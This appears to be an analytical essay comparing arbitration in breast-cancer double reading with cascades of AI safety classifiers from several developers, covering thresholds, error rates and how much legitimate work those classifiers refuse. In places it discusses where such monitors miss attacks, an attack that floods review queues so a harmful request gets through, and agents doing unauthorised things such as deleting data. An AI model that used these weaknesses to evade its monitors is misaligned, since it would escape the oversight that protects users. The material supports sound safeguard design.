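PRAIM's thresholds triggered different actions, which is one of the conditions under which different thresholds make sense. The study also had no comparison group with a single AI threshold. For both reasons, it doesn't show that two readers should differ in caution when their flags have the same effect.

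### Thresholds that don't stay put

Any benefit from a planned gap between two thresholds depends on keeping the gap. The ScreenTrustCAD researchers aimed to detect 2% more cancers and detected 4% more, and they warn that a threshold set on old data may need repeated adjustment. When Google's system ran on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites, its scores had shifted and the threshold needed recalibrating.

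An update can also change what a fixed cut-off means, as it did for Shire and Kim's probes. In another set of mammograms, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers that scored 10 hardly changed, going from 45.0% to 44.5%. A programme that kept its cut-off at 10 would therefore send a second reader more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but no more of the ones they miss.

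## Who should settle a disagreement, and how often are they right?

An arbiter is a third judge with its own threshold and errors. It prevents false alarms by overruling one of the first two judges, but the judge it overrules is sometimes right. Arbitration therefore helps only if the arbiter does well on cases where the first two disagree, and those can be much harder than average.

### A third reader in the Netherlands

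Between 2009 and 2011, pairs of Dutch radiologists read 84,927 screening mammograms, and the programme recalled every woman either radiologist flagged. About half of the readings were blinded. In the rest, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict (open reading). Researchers later had a third radiologist judge the cases on which the first two had disagreed, to find out what arbitration would have changed.

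| | Women recalled | Share of cancers detected | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded reading, recall if either flags | 3.4% | 83.2% | 22.3% |
| Blinded reading with arbitration | 2.2% | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| Open reading, recall if either flags | 2.8% | 76.0% | 23.2% |
| Open reading with arbitration | 2.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% |

After blinded reading, the third reader would have spared about 475 healthy women a recall and missed about 28 cancers that the programme found, or one missed cancer for every 17 false alarms avoided. The researchers thought this was too many missed cancers, but that judgement depends on how many false alarms a found cancer is worth. The usual Dutch threshold makes sense only if the answer is between 14 and 33, and 17 is near the bottom of that range. If a found cancer is worth 162 false alarms, as one American study estimated, this arbiter would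 have done far more harm than good.

Blinded reading with arbitration detected the same share of cancers as open reading without arbitration, but recalled about a fifth fewer women. If a programme can accept a detection rate of 76%, it does better to keep its readers independent and use an arbiter than to let the second reader defer to the first. Cooper and colleagues point out that the third reader made decisions retrospectively. A radiologist may use a different threshold when the decision determines whether a woman is actually recalled.

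Some arbiters add almost nothing. In the later Dutch series of 99,013 screens, 998 women were in the disputed group. The radiographers who took their mammograms had flagged 40 of the 100 women with cancer and 297 of the 898 without it, which gives a d′ of only about 0.2. Letting the radiographers settle the disputes would have cut recalls from 3.6% to 2.9% of women, but it would also have cut cancer detection by 8.5%. Radiographers elsewhere in the Netherlands found many cancers that radiologists had overlooked, so an opinion can be valuable across all mammograms even if it adds almost nothing on the disputed ones.

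### The women whom Norwegian meetings sent home

At consensus meetings in Norway's breast screening program, a third radiologist joins if the first two still can't agree. *Screening-detected breast cancers* covers 1,033,870 screens. The two readers disagreed on 5.3% of them, and these cases accounted for 23.6% of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists dismissed 40,312 cases at the meetings, including some that both readers had flagged. Of the women whose cases were dismissed, 117 later had interval cancers.

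Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed a later group of 487,118 women. A consensus meeting had dismissed the cases of 12.8% of the 911 women with interval cancers (by coincidence, also 117 women). Women whose cases were dismissed at consensus were more than twice as likely to have an interval cancer as women whom both readers had cleared.

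These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate the meetings were. The readers disagreed about 35,818 women. The meetings recalled 8,810 of them and dismissed the other 27,008. The recalls found 697 cancers. Of the women dismissed, 97 had an interval cancer and 243 had a cancer found at the next screen.

A dismissal was right about 99% of the time and a recall about 8% of the time, but both numbers mostly reflect how rare cancer is. If all 340 later cancers count as misses, the meetings caught 67% of the cancers and recalled 23% of the healthy women, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. That count is too harsh, because some of those cancers were probably not visible yet, or were in the other breast. If only the interval cancers count as misses, the detection rate is 88% and d′ is about 1.9, still below the 2.3 implied by the European figures for one radiologist reading ordinary mammograms.

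The missed cancers were serious. Interval cancers in women the meetings dismissed had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 11 mm and 16% for the disputed cancers the meetings recalled. Part of this difference arose because the missed cancers had longer to grow.

### What threshold should an arbiter use?

Cancer is much more common in disputed cases than in ordinary ones. In the first Norwegian series, screening found cancer in 0.54% of all women and 2.4% of those whose readings were disputed. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports almost the same rate from Coventry, where 5,635 arbitrations found 128 cancers (2.3%). The rate was 10% in the Dutch series with the radiographers, probably because Dutch radiologists flag so few women that even a single flag is a stronger sign of cancer. The base rate an arbiter faces therefore depends on the earlier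 judges' thresholds, and an arbiter who moves to another panel may need a new threshold.

The example service's two judges, each with a d′ of 3 and a threshold of 2.33, disagree on about 375 harmful and 19,800 harmless requests a day. One disputed request in 54 is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 overall. If a missed harm is as bad as 100 false refusals, applying the single-judge rule to disputed requests means refusing whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 0.53, instead of 10. An arbiter with the same d′ as the two judges should lower its threshold from 2.27 to 1.29.

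| How the service settles its disagreements | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Daily cost in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer them all | 375 | 0 | 37,500 |
| Refuse them all | 0 | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| Arbiter with d′ of 1, best threshold | 48 | 11,000 | 15,800 |
| Arbiter with d′ of 3, threshold 2.27 | 87 | 230 | 9,000 |
| Arbiter with d′ of 3, threshold 1.29 | 16 | 1,960 | 3,600 |

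An arbiter that keeps the threshold it would use alone more than doubles the loss from these disputes. It refuses only 230 harmless requests, but it answers 87 harmful ones.

The third row is probably more realistic, since disputed requests are often hard for the arbiter too. With a d′ of 1, an arbiter following its best policy refuses more than half of the harmless requests it sees, and that policy is only slightly better than refusing every disputed request.

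Arbiters can also review cases that both judges have flagged, as they do in some English centres. When a unit in Gateshead started doing this, the recall rate at women's first screens fell from 7.1% to 4.6%, and the cancer detection rate didn't fall, according to the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). But the national recall target dropped at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall in recalls was due to the arbiters. If AI judges share many false alarms, reviewing the cases they both flag may be a more useful job for an arbiter than settling their disagreements.

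### Should the second judge see the first verdict?

Open reading makes disagreements much rarer. In the first Dutch series, disputed cases made up 57.2% of recalls after blinded reading and 29.1% after open reading. This saves an arbiter a lot of work, but the open pairs also detected fewer cancers, so the drop in disagreements doesn't mean the readers had become more accurate.

Blinding seems to matter less in England, where an arbiter settles disagreements. Cooper and colleagues counted interval cancers over three years and found a detection rate of 82.4% with blinded reading and 82.6% with open reading. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 96.9% with blinding and 96.7% without, a small but statistically significant difference. As with the recall figures, other differences between the centres may have contributed to these results.

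How much a second reader defers also depends on who the first reader is. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 Scottish cases in which the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. Pairs that agreed more sent fewer cases to the arbiter but didn't find significantly more or fewer cancers. The study had only 11 readers, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

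*Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (Rhim and Goyal, 2014) shows that a perfectly rational judge often gains nothing from seeing an earlier verdict, even though that verdict is evidence. In the paper's model, judges with independent evidence vote in turn, and the system refuses if at least a fixed number of them flag. If the judges are equally good, their best thresholds are the same whether or not they can see the earlier votes.

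When a system with two judges refuses a request if either flags it, the second judge's verdict matters only if the first has cleared the request. The developer can therefore set the second judge's threshold for that situation in advance, and showing it the first judge's verdict adds no information it can use.

With three judges and a majority vote, a flag from the first judge affects the second judge's best threshold in two ways, which cancel out. Suppose each judge in the example service has a threshold of 1.85, the best setting for this rule when a missed harm is as bad as 100 false refusals. If the first judge flags a request, the odds that it is harmful rise 27-fold. That alone would justify lowering the second judge's threshold by 1.1 points. But a second flag would now refuse the request before the third judge could object, so the second judge needs stronger evidence, which raises the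 threshold by exactly 1.1 points.

The proof for larger panels assumes that the first judge keeps the same threshold in both cases, an assumption Rhim and Goyal checked numerically for up to nine judges. They also found that equally good judges should have identical thresholds in panels of up to seven. Arbitration by a third judge gives the same result as a majority vote of three, so an equally good arbiter should have the same threshold as the first two judges. In the example, leaving the first two judges at 2.33 and adjusting only the arbiter gives a total daily cost of about 10,000. Setting all three to 1.85 reduces it to 7,300.

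Seeing earlier verdicts can help when the judges differ in skill, but not under the "either" or "both" rule, where the argument for two judges still applies. Under a majority rule, seeing the votes lets the panel give its better members more influence than an equal vote would. In Rhim and Goyal's experiments with three judges, panels did best when the judge of middling skill voted first.

All of this assumes that each judge adjusts perfectly for the rule it is part of. Human readers evidently don't, and a language model that reads "another judge flagged this" probably won't either. A developer can instead use that information without showing it to the arbiter, by changing the threshold that the system applies to the arbiter's score. In the weighted-voting example, with a strong judge (75% detection, 1% wrong flags) and a weak one (65% and 10%), the odds of harm are about 18 times higher when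 only the strong judge flags than when only the weak one does. The arbiter's threshold should therefore be about one point lower in the first case.

### A stronger model as arbiter

Using a larger model, or one that reasons before it answers, to settle disputes between smaller models doesn't guarantee better judgments. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) finds that versions of the same model do equally well whether they reason before giving a safety label or give it directly. A small classifier that answered in one pass also did about as well as a far larger reasoning model. The usual tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, so a reasoning model could still be better at judging disputed requests, but it would have to be tested on them.

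Results from Na indicate how hard such requests can be. When a guard model handed off the half of its cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on the full set, so it must have been wrong on about 29% of the cases it handed off. An arbiter that is wrong on 17% of ordinary cases might do no better on these. One judge's low confidence and disagreement between two judges both pick out difficult cases, though they are different signals.

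### Judges that argue with each other

In a debate, models exchange arguments before one of them decides, much as radiologists do in a consensus meeting. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave each model a fixed role. A critic looks for safety violations in a model's answer, a defender disputes them, and a judge reads the exchange and gives a score from 1 to 10. They tested this on HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 human-labeled answers to attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

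Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With Qwen3-14B in every role, kappa was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round, 0.73 after three and 0.72 after five. Three rounds cost more than three times as much as no debate. GPT-4o, judging alone, reached 0.76 at about twice the cost of the three-round debate. Debate can therefore save money by making a small model nearly as good as a larger one, but it hasn't been shown to correct a strong judge's mistakes.

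In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), both sides argue from written policies that the system looks up for each case. The best version averaged 87% accuracy across eight test sets, compared with 86% for a panel of models that simply voted. The gap was much wider on a separate set of attacks that people had labelled, at about 91% to 78%. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a single model that reads a policy and gives a verdict without debate, scored 92% on the same attacks. So the advantage there may come mostly from having the right policy rather than from the debate. Looking up policies and debating also make CourtGuard slower.

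Outside safety, debate has a mixed record. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) compares a majority vote on models' first answers with a vote taken after the models have seen one another's reasoning. On a test of common-sense questions, debate always made the result worse. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes research in which models abandoned correct answers to join the majority. It also cites a finding that debate was no more accurate than independent answers when researchers combined both sets of answers in the same way.

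*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that plain debate often loses to a simple vote, but that on six sets of reasoning questions, debate beat voting after two changes. The models started with more varied answers, and they stated their confidence and took one another's confidence into account. The second change makes debate more like score pooling. Fixed roles like those in HAJailBench may also help, because a model told to defend an answer can't just agree with the critic.

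The system should record each judge's verdict before any form of debate starts. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the debate produced a better decision than a vote would have.

### Can people settle the disputes?

Human reviewers are usually the last resort, so the practical problem is choosing which cases to send them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to predict when a language model's moderation verdict is wrong, and accounts for the cost of errors and reviews when deciding what to escalate. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) studies a pipeline with three outcomes (allow, flag and review), and treats disagreement as a reason to ask a person.

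*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method with a stronger guarantee. The developer sets the maximum share of unsafe answers that can go without human review, and the method uses an AI judge's confidence to decide which answers people must review. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share of unsafe answers left unreviewed stayed close to that limit on a test set of 7,040 answers.

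About 30% of those answers were unsafe, however, and reviewers have far more to check when harm is rare. If the example service allows 5% of harmful requests to escape review, people would have to check about 88,600 requests a day with one judge. At 40 seconds each, roughly what a radiologist spends on a mammogram, this would take 123 people working eight hours without a break. Adding a second, independent judge would cut it to about 26,000 requests and 36 people. Even then, most users would not wait for a reviewer mid-conversation, so human review suits account bans and later audits better than live answers.

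The work is also unpleasant and repetitive. Suleymanov and colleagues mention the psychological burden on people who moderate toxic material. Because so few of the disputed requests are harmful, reviewers' attention probably slips sometimes. None of these studies measured how reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift.

Studies of radiologists have measured how much people defer to a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inside Precision Medicine reports that radiologists with more than 15 years of experience chose the right category on average 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were almost 80% and less than 20%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader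 performance on mammography* describes a different experiment, in which the median radiologist's detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared a case. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers.

People can also give the AI's opinion too little weight, as the Swedish radiologists did if they were too quick to dismiss cases that only the AI had flagged. The labelling of HAJailBench shows a simple way to prevent both errors. When the first reviewer's score and those of two AI judges differed by more than two points, two more people scored the answer without seeing the AI judges' assessments, so the AI judges affected which answers were reviewed again but not the verdict.

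### Answers between yes and no

A system can give a partial answer instead of helping fully or refusing. For the household-chemicals question, it could say which products are dangerous together and leave out how to make the gas. Suppose this partial answer fails a harmless user a fifth as badly as a refusal, and gives a harmful user a twentieth of the dangerous help. If a missed harm is as bad as 100 false refusals, the partial answer is best when the chance of harm is between about one in 480 and one in seven.

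The household-chemicals question, at one in 220, and the average disputed request, at one in 54, both fall inside this range. Giving a partial answer to every disputed request, with no arbiter, would produce a loss of about 5,800 a day, compared with 19,800 for refusing them all and 3,600 for using the good arbiter. The 5,800 depends on an invented figure, that a partial answer gives away a twentieth of the dangerous help. If it gave away half, the loss would be about 22,700, more than for refusing. Partial answers therefore suit topics where safety advice and dangerous instructions are easy to separate.

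A clarifying question is less promising as a test of intent, because a harmful user can lie. If 90% of harmless users and 80% of harmful ones gave a reassuring reply, that reply would only lower the chance of harm from one in 54 to about one in 60. The question is more useful for finding out what the person needs. A parent who explains that two cleaning products have spilled under the sink can get advice on ventilation, which is safe to give even if the story is made up.

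Some systems already have a label for cases in the middle. CourtGuard's judge gives one to three points for breaking policy and one to three for practical danger, and a total of four means "borderline". A label like this is useful only if it leads to a different action from the other two labels.

Another option is to let the disputed case go but check again soon. For breast screening, Martiniussen and colleagues propose screening dismissed women after one year instead of two. In their data, this would have meant about 79 extra screens for each cancer that later appeared, compared with 161 ordinary screens per cancer found, although the earlier check wouldn't have caught all of the later cancers. An AI service could similarly answer a disputed request and watch the rest of the conversation with a lower threshold, but this doesn't help if the first answer is enough to cause the harm.

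### When no arbiter is available

A system needs a default for when the arbiter is too slow, too expensive or unavailable. The Dutch programme's default was to recall, which led to more false alarms but the highest detection rate, as the first row of the table near the start of this comparison shows.

Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, tested a compromise on the same 84,927 screens. The programme would still recall women when one reader saw something clearly suspicious, and the third reader would judge only disputes over low-suspicion findings. After blinded reading, this would have cut recalls from 3.4% to 2.8% and the detection rate from 83.2% to 81.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. By these figures, the third reader would have avoided about 30 false alarms for each cancer missed. Extending arbitration to the more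 suspicious disputes would have avoided only about 12 more for each further cancer missed, so if arbitration time is short, it is best used on the weakest flags.

Suspicion is about how likely harm is, but an AI service also has to consider how bad the harm would be. In the earlier fraud example, one request in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 10 false refusals. In the biological weapons example, one request in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 100,000 false refusals. Suppose a separate pair of judges screens for each, with thresholds of 2.33.

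| Daily cost in false refusals | Refuse every disputed request | Answer every disputed request |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 19,800 | 3,750 |
| Biological weapons | 19,800 | 375,000 |

Refusing disputed requests in both categories costs 39,600 a day, and answering them in both costs almost ten times as much. Answering disputed fraud requests and refusing disputed weapons requests costs 23,550 a day. The developer can set these defaults in advance because they depend only on the request's category.

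Attackers may learn the defaults, though. If a service answers disputed requests whenever its reviewers are overloaded, someone can flood it with borderline questions and then send a harmful request. For the most severe harms, refusal has to remain the default however long the review queue gets.

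## How do deployed AI safeguards use more than one threshold?

A system needs fewer arbiters if one judge decides which requests another judge sees. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described such cascades, in which the first judge uses less compute than the second. The judges have very different thresholds because their flags have different consequences.

### Anthropic's two-stage cascade

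Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2025 version had one judge for the user's request and another for the model's answer, and it refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, replaces them with two judges in sequence, each of which reads the answer together with the request.

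The first judge reads every exchange and costs about a third as much to run as the second. Anthropic set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks that its testers had collected, so it flags about 10% of all traffic. The second judge reads only the flagged exchanges and decides whether to refuse. Its threshold is much higher, and on its own it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

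If the first judge's flags led straight to refusals, the service would refuse one request in ten. Most users never notice the flags because they only trigger a second reading. The example judge with a d′ of 3 would catch 39% of harmful requests if it could refuse only 0.05% of harmless ones. It passes on 96% of harmful requests when it can escalate 10% of harmless ones for a second reading.

The first threshold depends on how many harmful requests the developer is willing to miss, because the second judge reviews only the requests that the first passes to it. The second threshold depends on how many refusals users will tolerate.

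A cascade like this refuses only if both judges flag an exchange. The first judge saves computation, but in Anthropic's figures it doesn't noticeably reduce refusals. A single judge reading every exchange refused 0.038% of production traffic, and the cascade refused 0.036%. If the judges' errors were independent, a first judge that flags 10% of harmless traffic should cut the second one's false refusals tenfold. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different versions of the models, but the first judge seems to flag nearly everything the second one does. Some of those shared flags will be correct, and the rest are false alarms.

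| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judges for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One judge reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The first row is a newer build of the 2025 design, and it already refused far less than 0.38%, so most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% seems to have come from something other than the cascade. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

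### Replacing the first judge with a probe

In the two-stage version, the first judge uses about 77% of the compute because it checks every exchange. Escalating half as many exchanges would save only about another 12%. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first judge that used less compute, so it used a probe, which needs almost none.

In a month-long trial on live requests, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second judge. Nearly all the compute goes to running the second judge on those exchanges, and Anthropic reports that the total is about an eighth of what the earlier cascade used.

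On a test set of attacks, the probe alone did almost as well as the second-stage language-model classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A judge with that weakness is much more useful for escalating requests than for refusing them.

The final system also keeps the probe's score instead of reducing it to a flag. For escalated exchanges, it computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

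and refuses if the result is above a threshold. Each extra point from the probe lowers the classifier score needed for a refusal by about 1.2 points. The second judge's effective threshold therefore varies from case to case, as in the serial systems described earlier.

Pooling helps here partly because the judges make different errors. On the testers' attacks, a language-model classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's scores than with those of another language-model classifier. Pairing the classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing it with a second language-model classifier, which costs more. Anthropic tuned the weights on the same attacks it used to measure this gain, but equal weights did almost as well, so the tuning probably made little difference.

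These judges score an exchange repeatedly while the model is writing, and a single refusal ends the answer. A long answer therefore gives them many chances to raise a false alarm. To limit this, the probe averages its scores over recent tokens (words or pieces of words), so one odd word is unlikely to push the average over the threshold.

It is less clear that the final system is harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the two-stage version. At the two-stage version's rate, they would have expected to find about 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck.

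### Google DeepMind's undecided band

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, the probe can refuse a request on its own. Requests that score in the undecided band between its two thresholds go to a prompted language model, which makes the decision. The band doesn't need to be symmetrical. Kramár and colleagues first set the two limits at equal distances from the probe's ordinary threshold, then let them vary separately, because wrongly clearing a request and wrongly flagging one aren't equally serious.

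When the probe deferred about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either judge alone. Flash alone had an error rate of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%, using the weighted average described earlier, which penalises wrong flags on ordinary traffic most heavily. But the confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most of the settings. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best setting using the test data, which tends to make it look better than it is.

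The cascade's cost saving is much clearer than its gain in accuracy. They report that combining the probe and Flash can beat Flash's error rate at roughly 2% of its cost. But if all requests were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would alone cost about 8% as much as sending them all. Either the deferred requests are shorter than average or the two figures describe different settings.

Combining the two judges can work better than using either alone because they have different weaknesses. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages, while Flash missed 14%. In very long prompts, though, the probe missed 3% of attacks and Flash missed 6%.

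Sending more requests to the language model improved the results only up to a point. After that the error rate rose, presumably because Flash was overruling correct verdicts from the probe. Pairing the probe with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave worse results than pairing it with Flash at every level of cost. A developer therefore can't assume that the more expensive judge should make the final decision on every request.

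### What does the upper threshold add?

Anthropic's first judge can only clear or escalate, while Google's can also flag. This makes little difference to the arbiter's workload. In the earlier example of one judge with an undecided band, the arbiter read about 16% of traffic, or some 160,000 requests a day. Sending it the requests that scored above the band as well would add only about 950.

It would affect the errors, however. About 400 of those 950 requests are harmful. An arbiter that catches 95% of harmful requests would let 20 of them through, while sparing about 550 harmless users a refusal. If a missed harm is as bad as 100 false refusals, the 20 misses outweigh the refusals avoided, and the first judge should refuse these requests itself. It should send them to the arbiter if a missed harm is only as bad as 10 false refusals. A better arbiter would also strengthen the case for escalating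 everything the first judge flags.

Google used findings from this research when it added probes to the public version of Gemini. The cascade's error rates come from test sets, though, and could be higher or lower on real traffic.

### Strict and loose models in Qwen3Guard

The Qwen Team used its strict and loose models to label training data, not to screen users' requests. It needed them because few of its 1.19 million training examples had a borderline label. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team split the data in half, trained a strict and a loose model on each half, and had each pair label the half it hadn't seen. When the two models in a pair disagreed about an example, the team labeled it "controversial".

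Swapping the halves matters because a model can memorise the labels it was trained on. If two models had both memorised the same label for a borderline example, they would agree on it even if one was more cautious than the other.

The team adjusted each model's caution by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples in its training data, but its descriptions of the effect conflict. It reports that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, yet later says the strict model was trained on extra safe examples and the loose model on extra unsafe ones. The first description is more plausible, since a model trained mostly on safe text tends to label new text as safe. The team may have swapped the two names, so anyone copying the method would need to check which mixture produces which model.

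In the finished guard model, strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. The table shows F1 scores on English prompts for the largest, 8-billion-parameter version.

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
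| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| **Average** | **86.2** | **86.3** |

The team reports an average of 90.0 for the model, but that figure uses whichever mode did better on each test set. With either mode fixed in advance, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival model with a single setting. Having a choice of modes still helps a developer who has labelled examples of its own policy and can test which mode fits. A developer without such examples has to guess, and a wrong guess on Aegis or ToxicChat lowers the score by about 14 or 15 points.

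The choice of mode seems to matter more for prompts than for answers. In the smallest version of the model, the two modes differed by up to 13.9 points on English prompts but by at most 2.4 on English answers. Perhaps people who write safety policies disagree more about which prompts to allow than about which answers to allow.

The team defines the controversial label as covering content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application, but its method of assigning the label may also capture other text. If the training mixture mostly moves a model's threshold, the strict and loose models will disagree about any text that scores between their two thresholds. Text can score there because it is mildly harmful, because its meaning is unclear or because policies differ. Unlike the separate severity grades in FlexBench, disagreement between the two models doesn't distinguish these cases.

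### OpenAI's first tier looks for a topic

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a cascade of checks for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high detection rates first pick out content on these subjects. A model called Safety Reasoner then checks that content against a detailed policy. This reasoning takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some launches.

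OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity and for biological or chemical weapons. The larger GPT-5.6 models have two kinds of topic classifier in the first tier, one of which reads the model's activations. If any classifier flags a message, it goes to the second tier, a reasoning model that can block the answer. The system therefore uses the "either" rule within the first tier and the "both" rule between the tiers.

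A student's harmless question about vaccines should still go to the second tier, because it is about biology. The first tier's threshold determines how sure the system must be that a conversation is not about biology before it skips the check for harm. A low threshold sends more conversations to the second tier, which adds to the computing bill but has little effect on users unless the second tier makes a mistake.

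The larger models also have activation classifiers that look for signs of a harmful answer while the model is writing. When a classifier flags an answer, the system pauses the text shown to the user and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm makes the user wait briefly, so the classifiers' threshold can also be lower than one that leads straight to a refusal.

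### The published error rates

OpenAI tested the whole two-tier monitor for GPT-5.6 on difficult cases, some from real traffic and some synthetic. Specialists checked the examples. These are the detection rates:

| | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

"Overall" appears to mean that the monitor flagged the prompt, the answer or both. If its errors on prompts and answers had been independent, it would have caught 98.7% of the biology cases and 94.9% of the cybersecurity cases. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. The monitor evidently tends to miss the prompt and the answer in the same conversation, much as two similar judges miss the same request.

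OpenAI doesn't give a false-positive rate beside these figures, so outsiders can't work out the monitor's d′. It says the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. But a judge can flag ten times as much without getting better at recognising harm. In the example service, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.1 would make the judge flag about ten times as many requests. It would catch about 815 harmful requests a day instead of 500, and wrongly flag about 17,700 harmless ones instead of 1,350.

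OpenAI acknowledges that the measures can inconvenience benign users. It lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This reduces the harm of a false refusal, which justifies a somewhat lower threshold. If it halved that harm, the best threshold for the example judge would fall by 0.23.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an outside test that measured both kinds of error for the later GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the models with their safeguards on.

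| | Requests meant for refusal that it refused | Harmless requests refused | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% | 2.6 |

On this test, Astra's safeguards were more cautious than Sol's but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The difference is equivalent to lowering the threshold by about 0.65 standard deviations. Users with harmless biology questions got nearly five times as many refusals under Astra's safeguards as under Sol's.

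OpenAI's own tests give a better picture of the model itself. Without the monitors, Astra safely handled 99.8% of the most severe biology requests, up from 94.3% for Sol, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%. That raises d′ from about 3.9 to 4.9. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports more generally that Astra improves on both unsafe requests and unnecessary refusals. SecureBio's tests used different requests, probably including more borderline ones, which even a better model may misjudge.

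The model's own refusals act as another judge. For biology, OpenAI trains the model and the classifiers separately to "decorrelate" the safeguards, so that the model and the monitor are less likely to make the same mistakes. This is the right aim because similar judges often do. To find out whether separate training works, OpenAI would have to count how many of the harmful requests that the model answers also get past the monitor.

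### Flags that pause an agent

Astra has another monitor for tasks in which the model acts on a user's behalf. It looks for signs that the model itself is doing something the user didn't authorise, such as deleting data. OpenAI set the monitor's thresholds conservatively and warns that it can still miss misbehavior or step in too late.

A flag can have different consequences in different products. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a ChatGPT or Codex user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI concedes that extra checks can "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including defensive cybersecurity.

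The threshold can therefore be lower where a flag only prompts the user to confirm the action, as with the earlier judge, whose flags only trigger a review. But users who have to confirm many harmless actions may start approving them without reading the prompts, which limits how low the threshold can safely be.

### Different boundaries for different users

OpenAI also adjusts caution to the user. It trained Astra with a second, more conservative boundary for accounts that look risky. With this boundary, the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests (those with both defensive and offensive uses) that it would normally answer. Vetted researchers and security teams can get a more permissive setting.

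The threshold formula supports this, because the base rate differs between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 20 from suspicious accounts is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 from ordinary users and one in 100,000 from vetted users. If a missed harm is as bad as 100 false refusals, the example judge's threshold should be 0.95 for suspicious accounts, 2.27 for ordinary users and 3.80 for vetted users. The household-chemicals question, which scored 2, would be refused only if it came from a suspicious account.

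Astra completed far more security work with Daybreak Blue, the permissive setting for cybersecurity, than with the standard safeguards. In OpenAI's measurements, it created a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, in 2.4% of cases with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised test attacks on an organisation's own systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

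These figures also show how much legitimate work the standard safeguards block. A defender needs to know whether a flaw is exploitable before deciding how urgently to fix it, but the ordinary version of Astra will almost never build an exploit to help them find out. An attacker needs the same exploit, though, and if the two send identical requests, no judge can tell them apart from the text alone. Checking who is asking provides evidence that changing the threshold can't.

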